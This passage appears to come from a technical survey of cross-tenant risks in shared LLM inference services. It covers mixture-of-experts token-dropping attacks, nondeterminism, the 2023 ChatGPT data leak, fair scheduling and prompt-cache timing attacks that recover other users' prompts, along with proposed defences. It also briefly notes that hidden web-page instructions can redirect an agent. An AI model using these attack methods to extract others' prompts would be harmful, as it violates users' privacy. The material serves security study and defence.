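Each token goes to *k* of the *n* experts, and *C* sets how much spare capacity the designers allow. A full expert skips any further tokens, so a customer's result can depend on whether other customers' tokens reached that expert first.

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) demonstrated this on Mixtral, a model with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. A batch held eight prompts of 12 tokens, or 96 tokens, and with *C* at 1.6 each expert could accept 38. The first seven prompts were the attacker's, and the last was the victim's, a request for 1 + 1. The attacker's prompts filled one expert before the victim's token reached it, and the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1. Before the attack, the model gave 2 a probability of only 25.9 per cent. The attack failed once each expert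 could accept half of the batch's tokens.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, used a similar effect to read the prompt of another user in the same batch. In their setup, each expert chose the tokens it scored highest from the whole batch. If the attacker guessed the victim's next token correctly, the guess and the real token scored the same. When the two tied for an expert's last place, their order in the batch determined which one the expert dropped, and this changed the attacker's output. The researchers recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words.

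Both demonstrations relied on conditions that an ordinary customer could not arrange. Hayes and colleagues added the limit to Mixtral, which has none by default. Yona and colleagues used only the model's first two layers, replaced its router and rounded the router's weights to produce ties. The attacker also had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch and could have the secret message processed repeatedly.

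Operators have since found other ways to cope with busy experts. DeepSeek's technical report says that DeepSeek-V3 drops no tokens during inference. The deployment described in *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* spreads 256 experts over 320 GPUs, uses the other 64 GPUs for copies of the busiest experts, and updates the arrangement about every ten minutes. A busy expert may still slow its users down, but it processes their tokens.

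Newer research has brought the dependence back to increase speed. Each token may need only 8 of 128 experts, but 16 customers' tokens could need all 128 between them, and fetching those weights takes most of the time. *XShare* (2026) therefore proposes choosing one set of experts for the whole batch and limiting every token to that set. *BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) loads the experts whose absence would most change the batch's results, and a token whose preferred expert is missing gets its next choice among those loaded. With a generous limit, one model ran 60 per cent faster and lost at most 0.4 points of average accuracy.

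That average could hide larger losses for individual customers. If one customer writes in a rare language while everyone else in the batch asks about programming, that customer might lose the experts that matter most for the language. A customer who could fill most of a batch might cause this on purpose. Batching otherwise keeps each customer's results independent of other customers' requests, and an operator who adopts such a method gives up that independence.

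### Answers that change with the load

Even without experts, a reply can vary with the size of the batch because computers round their results. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 each time. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up. A model adds up thousands of numbers for each result, and the engine groups them in whichever way is fastest for the current batch.

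Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason a service can give different answers to the same prompt even when it always picks the most probable token. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that token. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on the SGLang engine and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

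Mixture-of-experts models may be more sensitive to batch conditions than ordinary models, since a rounding difference can send a token to another expert, but there is little evidence for this. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test under five batch conditions in which an ordinary model gave two versions of a reply and a mixture-of-experts model gave four. When the researchers repeated the test more carefully, the ordinary model gave one version and the mixture-of-experts model gave two.

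This technically breaks noninterference, but it reveals very little. The grouping depends on the number of tokens in the batch, not their content, and a customer can learn about the load more easily by timing replies. The practical harm is to anyone who needs to repeat a result, such as an auditor checking that a provider ran the model it charged for.

Engineers can remove the variation with batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and a batch-invariant one adds a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. The engine must also choose its kernels without regard to the batch, since two batch-invariant kernels may round differently from each other. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the scheduler and the cache must give the kernels consistent inputs.

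The engines' own deterministic modes do this by always using one conservative kernel for each operation. Xin and colleagues found that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings. Their own system reduced this to between 1.04 and 1.17 times by keeping the faster kernels and holding constant only the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches with dummy tokens so that the batch's shape, and therefore the order of addition, stays the same.

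A slow deterministic mode can also let one customer delay others. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), an engine was serving ten requests when it received an eleventh that required repeatable output. The whole batch had to switch to the slower kernels, and total output fell by 56 per cent.

### Replies that reach the wrong person

The best-documented mix-up between users of an AI service happened outside the model. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI kept user information in Redis, a database that its servers reached through a shared pool of connections. According to OpenAI, if a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the answer, the answer could stay in the connection and go to the next request that used it.

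A change to OpenAI's servers that day caused a surge of cancelled requests (cside, *AI API security*, 2026). About 1.2 per cent of ChatGPT Plus subscribers may have had their names, billing addresses and partial card details shown to someone else. As with the modem flaw in Multics, the software treated any data that arrived on a connection as belonging to the connection's current user.

In June 2026 several customers of Anthropic's API reported receiving what looked like answers to other people's prompts. Anthropic's status page recorded only "elevated errors", and the company had not confirmed any exposure when cside, a web-security company, wrote about the reports. Such cases are hard for outsiders to judge because models sometimes produce irrelevant text on their own. The operator can also find them hard to judge. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that when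 three infrastructure bugs made Claude's replies worse in August 2025, the first complaints were difficult to tell from normal variation in users' feedback.

### Starvation

The usual protection against a customer who sends too much work is a rate limit on each account, in both requests and tokens. A limit on requests alone would not be enough, because a single prompt of 100,000 tokens takes 49 steps to process at 2,048 tokens per step.

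Rate limits control load only roughly. A limit of 3,000 requests a minute, enforced second by second, still lets 50 requests arrive together. If the operator sets the limits low enough for all customers to use their full allowance at once, the GPUs are idle most of the time. If the limits are higher, customers can together overload the service while each stays within its own limit. Serving queued requests in order of arrival then favours whichever customer sent the most.

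Ying Sheng and colleagues proposed a fairer method in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024). The scheduler keeps a counter for each customer and works as follows:

1. When there is room in the batch, it admits a request from the customer with the lowest counter among those with requests waiting.
2. It adds the cost of the prompt to that customer's counter at once, and the cost of the reply token by token, since nobody can tell in advance how long a reply will be.
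3. When a customer with nothing waiting sends a new request, it raises that customer's counter to the lowest counter among the customers already waiting, unless it is higher already.

Suppose a prompt token costs 1 and an output token 2. Ana's requests have 1,000 prompt tokens and 500 output tokens, so each costs 2,000. Ben's have 200 and 150, so each costs 500. Both have many requests waiting, and for simplicity the engine serves one at a time, starting with Ana if their counters are equal:

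| Request served | Ana's counter | Ben's counter |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2,000 | 0 |
| Ben | 2,000 | 500 |
| Ben | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Ben | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Ben | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Ana | 4,000 | 2,000 |

The scheduler serves four of Ben's requests for each of Ana's, and both users receive the same amount of service. If Ana had put 50 requests in a first-come, first-served queue just before Ben arrived, he would have had to wait for all of them.

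The third rule stops customers from saving up service. Suppose Ben leaves when his counter is at 2,000 and returns when Ana's has reached 10,000. The rule restarts his counter at 10,000. Otherwise, he could run 16 requests in a row before she got another turn.

Sheng and colleagues proved that if two customers always have requests waiting, the difference in the service they receive never exceeds a fixed bound. The scheduler is also work-conserving, so Ana can use the whole machine while Ben is away and will notice the slowdown when he returns.

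On large commercial services, this effect may be too small to detect. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao sent a prompt of either about 100,000 tokens or 64 tokens to the services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and sent short requests around the same time. The delays to the short requests did not differ between the two prompts by more than measurement noise. Large services presumably spread requests over so many instances that two requests seldom share one.

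A fair scheduler does not prevent every kind of starvation. In 2025 vLLM's developers fixed several flaws that let a single request crash the server, for example by asking for output that matched an invalid pattern. Such a crash starved other customers just as a CTSS user's program did when it locked up the processor.

Attackers can also target GPU memory, which has to hold the KV cache of every reply in progress. When space runs out, the engine interrupts some replies and may have to recompute their keys and values later. Sun and Xiao cite an attack by Wang and colleagues in which a customer sends regular requests, infers how full the cache is from the gaps between its own output tokens, and times a denial of service to do the most harm. Capping the memory each account can occupy would address this more directly than limiting requests per minute, but the engine would need to receive the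 account's identity with each request.

### Many people behind one key

Even if the gateway passes the account on, the account may not correspond to a person. A company that builds an application on a model usually sends all its users' requests under its own key. Resellers and relays also forward other people's requests through their own accounts, on a larger scale. Sun and Xiao report that they and others have observed relays that merge their clients' identities, so the provider sees all the requests as coming from one high-volume customer.

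The provider's protections then apply to the relay's account as a whole rather than to each of its users. If a relay has 50 users, one heavy user can exhaust the rate limit for the other 49. A scheduler that treats accounts equally gives the relay as much service as a customer with their own account, so each of the relay's users gets, on average, a fiftieth of what that customer gets. If the provider suspends the account because one user broke its rules, all 50 lose access.

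Agents cause a similar problem within a single person's account. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, and one person may run several at once with the same key. Sun and Xiao argue in *Isonomy* that permission to send requests and charge them to an account should not include permission to learn about the account's other requests. The distinction matters little when one person writes every prompt and only that person reads the answers. But an agent sends requests that nobody reviews, and a web page with hidden instructions can make it send requests for somebody else's benefit. A thief with a stolen key can also send requests from the account.

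Only the relay or the application can tell its users apart, so it would have to label every request with its user or task. The provider cannot check these labels. If the provider gave each label a full share of the machine, a relay could invent 50 users and receive 50 shares. The provider can avoid this by dividing the machine among customer accounts and using the labels only to divide each account's share among its users.

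## What a shared prompt cache reveals

A prompt cache keeps a prompt's keys and values after its request ends so that later requests can reuse them. This doesn't change the model's output, and vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* calls the technique "almost a free lunch". But when customers share a cache, the time saved can reveal to one customer what another has sent.

### How the engine finds a match

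The engine needs a quick way to find stored text without comparing each new prompt with every old one. vLLM gives each full block of 16 tokens a cache key, a label for looking it up. (Cache keys are unrelated to the keys that attention uses.) If *H* is a hash function, the cache keys are

*K*₁ = *H*(tokens of block 1)

*Kⱼ* = *H*(*Kⱼ*₋₁, tokens of block *j*)

Each block's cache key includes the previous block's key, so it identifies all the text up to the end of its block. This is necessary because a token's stored values depend on everything before it, so the same words need different values after a different opening.

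In the following example, every word is one token and a block holds four:

| Customer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | You are a tax | adviser. Answer this question: | Can I deduct rent? | – |
| Ben | You are a tax | adviser. Answer this question: | Must I declare gifts? | – |
| Cleo | Hello. You are a | tax adviser. Answer this | question: Can I deduct | rent? |

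The formula doesn't depend on who sent the prompt, so Ana's and Ben's first two blocks have the same cache keys. If Ana's request comes first, the engine reuses those blocks for Ben and computes only his third. Cleo asks Ana's question word for word, but her greeting shifts every block, so she shares no blocks with either of them. The engine doesn't cache her last word, because that word doesn't fill a block.

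The engine looks up a new prompt's cache keys in order and stops at the first one that is missing. When memory runs short, vLLM discards the least recently used blocks. According to Sun and Xiao, commercial providers say they keep cached text for about five minutes to 24 hours.

All this assumes that two different texts never produce the same cache key. If they did, the model would use one customer's stored text in place of another's. vLLM has used SHA-256, a cryptographic hash, by default since version 0.11, and its developers warn that faster hashes could in theory leak private information this way. vLLM also lets operators add other values to the hash, such as a salt for each customer, which prevents matches between customers.

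### What a quick reply tells a stranger

On an NVIDIA A100, Addagada measured the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the reply. For a prompt with 2,119 tokens of shared opening text, the delay was 149.6 milliseconds when the text was not in the cache and 32.8 milliseconds when it was. A customer who sends a text for the first time and gets the quicker reply can infer that someone else sent it recently. Memory deduplication leaked information in a similar way, through slow writes.

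A cache hit doesn't show who sent the text. A guess also has to match from the first token to the end of a block, which strongly protects free text because a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows about 10⁸³ possible blocks of 16 tokens.

The protection is much weaker for applications that put each user's details into a fixed template. Addagada's example is a request to show an account's transactions for a certain month. Someone who knows the wording has to guess only the account number, and an eight-digit number has 10⁸ possible values. Checking whether a given number is in the cache takes a single request, whatever the block size.

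Each check also changes the cache, because the engine stores the guessed text. If an observer repeats the same request, the response may be fast only because of the first attempt, so the observer cannot simply average many timings of one text to remove the noise.

### The audit of commercial services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They used only their own accounts, and prompts of 5,000 random letters that nobody else would have sent. They tried to produce a cache hit by sending a prompt from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95 per cent from another. They produced a miss by sending a new random prompt. Each test compared 250 response times from attempted hits with 250 from misses.

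If a provider doesn't cache prompts, both sets of times come from the same distribution. The researchers checked this with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let *F*(hit, *t*) be the share of attempted hits that returned a first token within time *t*, and *F*(miss, *t*) the same share for misses. The test finds the time at which the gap between them is widest:

*D* = maximum over *t* of [*F*(hit, *t*) − *F*(miss, *t*)]

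With *n* times in each set, the probability of a gap this wide arising by chance is roughly

*p* ≈ *e*^(−*nD*²)

Suppose 60 per cent of the attempted hits return within 200 milliseconds, but only 20 per cent of the misses do. Then *D* is at least 0.4, and *p* is at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Gu and colleagues accepted a result only if *p* was below 10⁻⁸, which requires a gap of about 27 percentage points, and they set a stricter limit where they ran several tests. These limits made a false alarm very unlikely.

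"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reports caching at eight providers. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), one customer could get cache hits on an unrelated customer's text. At OpenAI, this happened with an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search, while the chat model shared its cache only within an organisation. Anthropic, the eighth provider, also shared its cache only within an organisation, as its documentation stated.

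An observer who can detect a difference across 250 samples may still misclassify individual replies. The researchers measured how well individual replies could be classified. Their metric was average precision, which would be about 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. Most services scored around 0.8, and the score fell towards 0.5 as the prompts, or the parts they shared, became shorter.

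The test could also miss caching. DeepSeek's service reported cache hits in its replies, but the researchers found no difference in its response times, so the count of eight is a minimum. With the OpenAI and Azure embedding models, they detected caching only after the first account had sent each prompt 25 times, possibly because requests went at random to servers with separate caches.

The same timings also showed that in OpenAI's embedding model, each token depends only on the tokens before it. Some embedding models work this way and others don't, and OpenAI had not said which kind it used. The cache hits occurred between prompts with the same opening but different endings, and a model can reuse an opening in that case only if its tokens don't depend on what follows.

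Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

### Reconstructing a prompt

The audit tested for texts the researchers already knew. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PromptPeek, an attack that recovered unknown prompts one token at a time.

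PromptPeek relied on the order of replies instead of their speed. It targeted SGLang, which at the time gave priority to the waiting request whose opening had the longest match in its cache, so that it could reuse as much stored work as possible. If someone had sent "Imagine you are an IT expert", a guess that began "Imagine you are an" would match one more token than one that began "Imagine you are the", so the engine would serve it sooner. A language model on the attacker's own machine suggested likely next tokens, and each correct guess became the start of the next one.

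The tests used a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model on a single A100 GPU. The attacker knew how the engine scheduled requests and how the model divided text into tokens, and could send many requests. The engine kept stored text as long as it had memory for it.

| What the attacker already knew | Prompts recovered at least in part | Average share of the text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 per cent | 81 per cent |
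| The user's input, but not the template | 98 per cent | 91 per cent |
| The template, but not the user's input | 99 per cent | 99 per cent |

The middle column makes the attack look more successful than it was because it counts partial recoveries. With no prior knowledge, the attack fully recovered 899 of 1,000 simple instructions but only 56 of 180 prompts from a commercial marketplace. The marketplace prompts contained typing errors, emojis and odd layouts, and took an average of 4,843 guesses each.

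Knowing the template greatly reduced the number of requests an attacker needed. In one case, an attacker used 60 requests to recover a user's sex, age, weight and height from a health prompt. In another, recovering the first part of the word "Frankish" took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it.

Only one simulated user was sending prompts during these measurements. In a separate test with more users, the attack recovered nearly the whole prompt with up to about 200 users. Beyond that, other users' text began to push the target's text out of memory. Each user sent 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users together sent less than one request a second. Wu and colleagues did not try the attack on a public cloud, where a guess might reach a different GPU from the one holding the target's text.

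In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), Song, Pang and colleagues had already recovered text using only the time a model took to return its first token. In a local test, they could tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether a single additional token was in the cache. They recovered applications' hidden instructions with 89 per cent accuracy, using about 111 queries per token.

Gu and colleagues could not do the same on commercial services. They could not reliably detect one additional token, and a single wrong token spoils every later guess. They thought the local result was unlikely to carry over because the local test had no network delays, used knowledge of the likely prompts and cleared the cache between attempts.

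Changes to the engines have since made reconstruction harder. SGLang now serves requests in order of arrival by default, which removes the signal that PromptPeek used. vLLM no longer allows blocks of a single token, so an attacker has to guess 16 tokens at once. Neither change prevents someone from checking a complete guess, such as a filled-in template.

### A saving that passes down the queue

All these methods focused on the request that got the hit. In a November 2026 paper, Sun and Xiao showed that each request waiting behind it also finishes earlier, by the full time the hit saved.

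Suppose four requests are waiting, and for simplicity the engine processes them one at a time. Request A normally needs 80 milliseconds of prefill but only 10 if its opening is in the cache:

| Request | Prefill time | Finishes if A misses | Finishes if A hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 ms, or 10 after a hit | 80 ms | 10 ms |
| B | 20 ms | 100 ms | 30 ms |
| C | 40 ms | 140 ms | 70 ms |
| D | 60 ms | 200 ms | 130 ms |

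A cache hit on A saves the GPU 70 milliseconds of work once, but all four requests finish 70 milliseconds earlier, even if B, C and D contain none of the cached text. This is because the scheduler is work-conserving, meaning it doesn't leave the GPU idle while requests are waiting. Anyone who sent all four requests could detect the hit from when the replies to B, C and D arrive, so delaying A's reply would not hide it.

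Sun and Xiao measured the effect on an otherwise idle vLLM server with one NVIDIA L40S GPU and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When a request reused 1,024 tokens of cached text, each of the 16 requests behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

A much smaller hit can have a larger effect because the engine limits the number of tokens per step. If the waiting requests exactly fill their steps, 16 extra tokens push the end of one request into the next step, and that request has to wait for the whole step to finish. In one such test, a 16-token hit made seven of the eight requests behind it finish 156 to 162 milliseconds earlier.

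To compare signals, Sun and Xiao used the observer's advantage:

advantage = *P*(answers "cached" when it is) − *P*(answers "cached" when it is not)

An observer's advantage is the rate at which they answer "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the rate at which they do so when it is not. Rates of 99 and 1 per cent give an advantage of 0.98, and guessing gives 0. For the 16-token hit, the first-token time of the request that got the hit gave an advantage of only 0.07, while the requests behind it gave 0.987.

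Sun and Xiao also ran a harder test on a busy server, replaying a record of real traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their observer sent groups of short requests before and after the guess to see where the engine's steps began and ended. At up to half of the server's capacity, one reading identified cached texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens with an advantage of at least 0.98. For the 1,024-token text, the older method of timing the guess itself had an advantage of at most 0.19 at a quarter and half of capacity, because queueing delays hid the signal.

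Another test used an application that looks up passages from Wikipedia to answer questions. The observer had to identify which of four passages the application had retrieved first for another user. The observer was right 97 per cent of the time on an idle server and 85 per cent at half capacity, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The observer knew when the user asked the question, which would often be hard to find out in practice.

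### How load, routing and rarity weaken the reading

Other evidence also indicates that load hides the older signal, first-token timing. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) tested a vLLM server while real users were using it. The average gap between hits and misses fell from 0.78 standard deviations to 0.21 once two programs were sending additional requests, and adding more programs made no clear further difference. Tests on quiet servers therefore overstate how reliable first-token timing is.

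Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the gap also shrinks on faster GPUs and grows with longer shared text and larger models. Gu and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size when they tested a commercial service. The provider may have run its larger models on more GPUs, which would have reduced the difference.

Sun and Xiao's method is more robust, but it depends on few other requests arriving in the short interval it measures. It also weakens when the provider runs several instances of the model:

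| Test | Length of text, tokens | Advantage at a quarter of capacity | Advantage at half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | 1,024 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 |
| Two instances, cache-aware routing | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Four instances, cache-aware routing | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Two instances, routing that ignores the cache | 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Four instances, routing that ignores the cache | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
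| One instance of a 70-billion-weight model | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Cache-aware routing helps the observer by sending the guess to the instance that holds the matching text. Routing that ignores the cache sends the guess there only by chance, but it also reduces the cache's benefit to honest customers in the same proportion.

At high load, the usual problem is that the text leaves the cache before the observer checks for it. With the 70-billion-weight model at half capacity, the observer's own requests helped push the text out. With the smaller model at three quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 across three sets of trials.

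Even a reading with a high advantage can mislead if the text is rare. Let *r* be the share of the observer's guesses that really are in the cache, *h* the share of those that the method detects, and *f* its rate of false alarms. The probability that a positive answer is right is

*rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

In Sun and Xiao's trials, the hit rate, *h*, was almost 1, and the false-positive rate, *f*, was below 0.61 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If one guess in 100 is in the cache, a positive answer is right at least 62 per cent of the time. If only one in 1,000 is, that minimum falls to 14 per cent. Testing a long list of account numbers would therefore produce many false matches, while checking a single likely guess would be much more reliable.

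The method also tests only whether a given text is in the cache. Extracting an unknown prompt would take many readings while that prompt stayed in memory, and Sun and Xiao did not demonstrate this.

They also did not try the method on a commercial service, whose step limits, routing and cache retention they did not know. Commercial providers now generally restrict each cache to one organisation, workspace or account, so a stranger with a separate account should get no hits from another customer's prompts. This does not protect people whose requests pass through the same account from each other. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) investigates whether OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, reintroduces cache sharing between its users by sending their requests under its own credentials.

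## Separating prompt caches or hiding their hits

An operator can stop quick replies from revealing other tenants' text by keeping a separate cache for each tenant, but then the engine has to recompute the same keys and values when several tenants send the same text. The operator can also keep one cache for everyone and delay the replies that use it, so that they arrive no sooner than the others. Several designs share only text that seems harmless.

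### Salting the cache key

A cache salt enters the hash for a prompt's first block:

*K*₁ = *H*(salt, tokens of block 1)

Because the cache keys form a chain, prompts with different salts never match, even if their text is identical. With a salt for each customer, Ana and Ben would each have their own copy of the tax adviser's instructions. Addagada proposes calculating the salt from the customer's authenticated identity and a secret that only the server holds, so nobody can work out another customer's salt. This adds one short calculation per request.

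Pennas and colleagues list the boundaries that the main services use:

| Service | Who shares a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation |
| Anthropic | One workspace (previously one organisation) |
| Azure OpenAI | One subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | One account |
| Google Vertex AI | One project |
| vLLM | Everyone, unless the operator adds salts |

vLLM's developers added the salt option after the disclosure of a timing leak in its shared cache, registered as CVE-2025-46570. Each request can carry its own salt, so the operator can draw the boundary around an account, a conversation or a single request.

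How much separate caches slow a model's responses depends on how often users repeat each other's text rather than their own. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of reuse in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*. In one collection of chatbot conversations, the reuse rate was 25 per cent between users and 7 per cent within one user's requests. In a collection of multi-turn chats, it was 9 per cent between users and 31 per cent within one user's requests. Giving each user a separate cache lengthened the wait for the first token by 2 to 9 per cent on a model with 13 billion weights, and by 8 to 39 per cent on one with 70 billion.

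On a fully loaded service, the loss of throughput follows from the number of prompt tokens the engine has to compute. If a share *c* of them comes from the cache without salts, and a share *d* with salts, the service keeps roughly

(1 − *c*) / (1 − *d*)

of its throughput. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao measured the loss on two instances of a Llama model. Most requests in their "session workload" continue an earlier conversation. A second workload has more reuse between accounts, because more of its prompts concern the same documents.

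| Workload | Salt | Prompt tokens from the cache | Throughput kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | None | 61.8 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Session | One per account | 59.7 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Session | One per request | 0 | 38 per cent |
| More reuse between accounts | None | 56.8 per cent | 100 per cent |
| More reuse between accounts | One per account | 46.1 per cent | 80 per cent |
| More reuse between accounts | One per request | 0 | 43 per cent |

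The formula matches these measurements closely. For account salts on the session workload it gives 0.382 / 0.403, or 95 per cent.

Account salts therefore prevent few cache hits when people mostly reuse their own text, but they don't protect people who share an account, such as the users of a relay. Sun and Xiao tested this by having an observer send guesses from the victim's own account to identify which of eight long prompts the victim had sent. The observer succeeded in 28 per cent of trials, both with account salts and with no protection, compared with 12.5 per cent expected by chance.

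A separate salt for each request closes this gap but prevents reuse even between turns of the same conversation. A separate salt for each conversation would be a reasonable compromise. In the session workload, 89 per cent of the reusable tokens repeat text from the same conversation, so by the formula such salts would keep about 85 per cent of the throughput. Because the provider sees only accounts, Sun and Xiao recommend in *Where the Savings Go* that services accept an isolation key from the relay or application that knows its users, and use it as the salt.

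### Sharing only part of a prompt

Many prompts consist of a long template, which is the same for everyone, followed by a short private part. KVGov, Addagada's design, can put the salt where the private part begins. If that is block *j*, then

*Kⱼ* = *H*(salt, *Kⱼ*₋₁, tokens of block *j*)

The earlier blocks have no salt, so everyone can reuse them. Ana and Ben would share the two blocks of instructions, but Ben could no longer check whether Ana had asked about rent.

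Addagada estimated the benefit for a prompt of 2,119 tokens, 2,000 of them in the template. The engine would compute 8 blocks instead of 133 and produce the first token in about 41 milliseconds, compared with 150 without a cache and 33 with the whole prompt cached. The time saved would be 93 per cent of that saved by caching the whole prompt, but 63 per cent with a template of 1,500 tokens. Addagada extrapolated these estimates from two measured times and tested the protection only in simulation.

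vLLM's salt option applies from the first block, so its developers would have to add a way to start later. Someone also has to determine where the private part begins. An observer can still learn that somebody recently used a template, which may be sensitive if, for instance, the template belongs to a clinic.

SafeKV, the design by Chu and colleagues, tries to find the private text automatically. Every new block starts out private, so only the user who created it can reuse it. Software then checks the text without delaying the reply. Fixed patterns catch email addresses, telephone numbers and the like. A small language model checks for less obvious personal information, and the service's main model checks the cases that the small one classifies with low confidence. Any user can then reuse the blocks that pass.

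In Chu and colleagues' tests, SafeKV delivered 1.36 to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches. On a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, users waited 50 per cent longer for the first token with separate caches than with full sharing, but only 12 per cent longer with SafeKV. SafeKV's protection depends on how accurately it judges the text. Its small model was right about 97 per cent of the time on simple examples, but only about half the time on longer prompts with more context. Pennas and colleagues built their own version of SafeKV and found that it missed indirect clues, such as a remark that the writer worked in the city's only bakery.

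SafeKV can also make a block private again if its use looks suspicious. It checks the ratio of different users to hits, but Chu and colleagues say in one place that an unusually high ratio triggers the change and in another that an unusually low one does. Either way, the block becomes private only after someone has probed it, and a single probe may be enough for an attacker.

CachePrune also shares only text that it classifies as harmless. According to Sun and Xiao, its strictest setting shares only the fixed instructions that applications use and the documents that applications retrieve. But applications retrieve documents based on the user's question, so sharing even public documents can reveal what someone asked about, as in Sun and Xiao's test with Wikipedia passages.

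CacheSolidarity, a system by Pennas and colleagues, records who created each block instead of judging the text. When a second user reuses some of those blocks, the system flags the last one the two prompts share. Other users then can't reuse the creator's blocks beyond the flagged one.

Suppose Ana sends a template followed by her name, and Ben sends the same template followed by his. Ben's request puts a flag at the end of the template. If Cleo then guesses Ana's name correctly, the engine reuses the template but computes the name again, just as it would for a wrong guess. If Cleo had guessed before Ben's request, she would have got a full hit because there was no flag yet. CacheSolidarity also can't protect private text in a prompt's first block, because there is no earlier block to flag.

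In simulated attacks on four collections of real prompts, the first-guess gap exposed 1.5 to 5 per cent of the prompts that contained private information, and the first-block gap exposed at most 1.35 per cent. With CacheSolidarity, users waited on average 5 to 10 per cent longer for the first token than with unrestricted sharing. CacheSolidarity reused up to 70 per cent more text than separate caches did.

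Sun and Xiao detected another tenant's first hit with an advantage of about 0.98. The flags also leaked, with nearly the same advantage, because a flag left by the victim's request changes how much of a later guess can hit. They detected nothing in their tests for *Isonomy*, where other accounts had already flagged the template.

CacheSolidarity can turn off its protection when hits and misses take about the same time to return a first token, as they do on a busy server. This may be a mistake, because the requests waiting behind a hit can still reveal it when the server is busy. However, Sun and Xiao did not test this feature.

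### Delaying replies

The simplest way to hide a hit is to hold its reply until a miss would have finished. Gu and colleagues suggested this in their audit of commercial services, since the provider would still save GPU time. But every request queued behind the hit still finishes earlier than it would behind a miss. Sun and Xiao assumed that the provider had hidden the hit's own timing perfectly, and still detected hits with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 from a single guess.

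The operator could instead add a random delay to every reply. Suppose the delays are independent and exponentially distributed with mean *μ*. An observer sends *k* short requests just ahead of the guess and *k* just behind it. A cache hit lets the server process the second group earlier by a time *s* but doesn't affect the first group.

The observer looks only at the earliest reply in each group. The shortest of *k* such delays averages only *μ*/*k*, so sending more requests removes most of the added noise. The difference between the two groups' shortest delays has a Laplace distribution with scale *μ*/*k*. Shifting that distribution by *s* gives the observer an advantage of

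1 − *e*^(−*ks*/(2*μ*))

To keep the advantage at or below *ε*, the operator therefore needs a mean delay of at least

*μ* ≥ *ks* / (2 ln(1/(1 − *ε*)))

A hit on 1,024 tokens saved about 68 milliseconds in Sun and Xiao's tests. With eight requests in each group and a limit of 0.1 on the advantage, the mean delay has to be at least

8 × 68 / (2 × 0.105) ≈ 2,600 milliseconds

Hiding a saving of 68 milliseconds would thus delay every customer's replies by an average of 2.6 seconds. The calculation assumes that the engine's own timing varies very little. KVGov's optional noise, with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, is far too small. When Sun and Xiao added it to recordings from an idle engine, they still detected 1,024-token hits with an advantage of about 0.99.

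### Why a visible benefit is also a signal

Better engineering can reduce these delays, but Sun and Xiao proved a limit that applies to any design. Suppose Ben gets quicker replies because *m* other accounts have sent the same text as he has. Now replace that text with random text in the other accounts' requests, one account at a time. If nobody can detect any single replacement with an advantage above *ε*, then all *m* replacements together change what Ben observes by at most *mε*. After the last one, he gets no benefit from the others' text, so his benefit at the start can't have been large either:

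average benefit ≤ *R* × *m* × *ε*

*R* is the difference between the best and worst outcomes considered. If Ben's wait is between zero and one second, *R* is 1,000 milliseconds. With three other accounts and a leakage of 0.01, he can save at most 30 milliseconds on average. With zero leakage, he saves no time, and only the provider can gain from the shared text.

The proof covers customers who stay within their rate limits, on models whose speed does not depend on the content of the text. It applies no matter how the provider uses customers' identities. But it is of little use for very popular text. With 1,000 other accounts and the same leakage, the bound is 10 seconds, more than Ben could possibly save.

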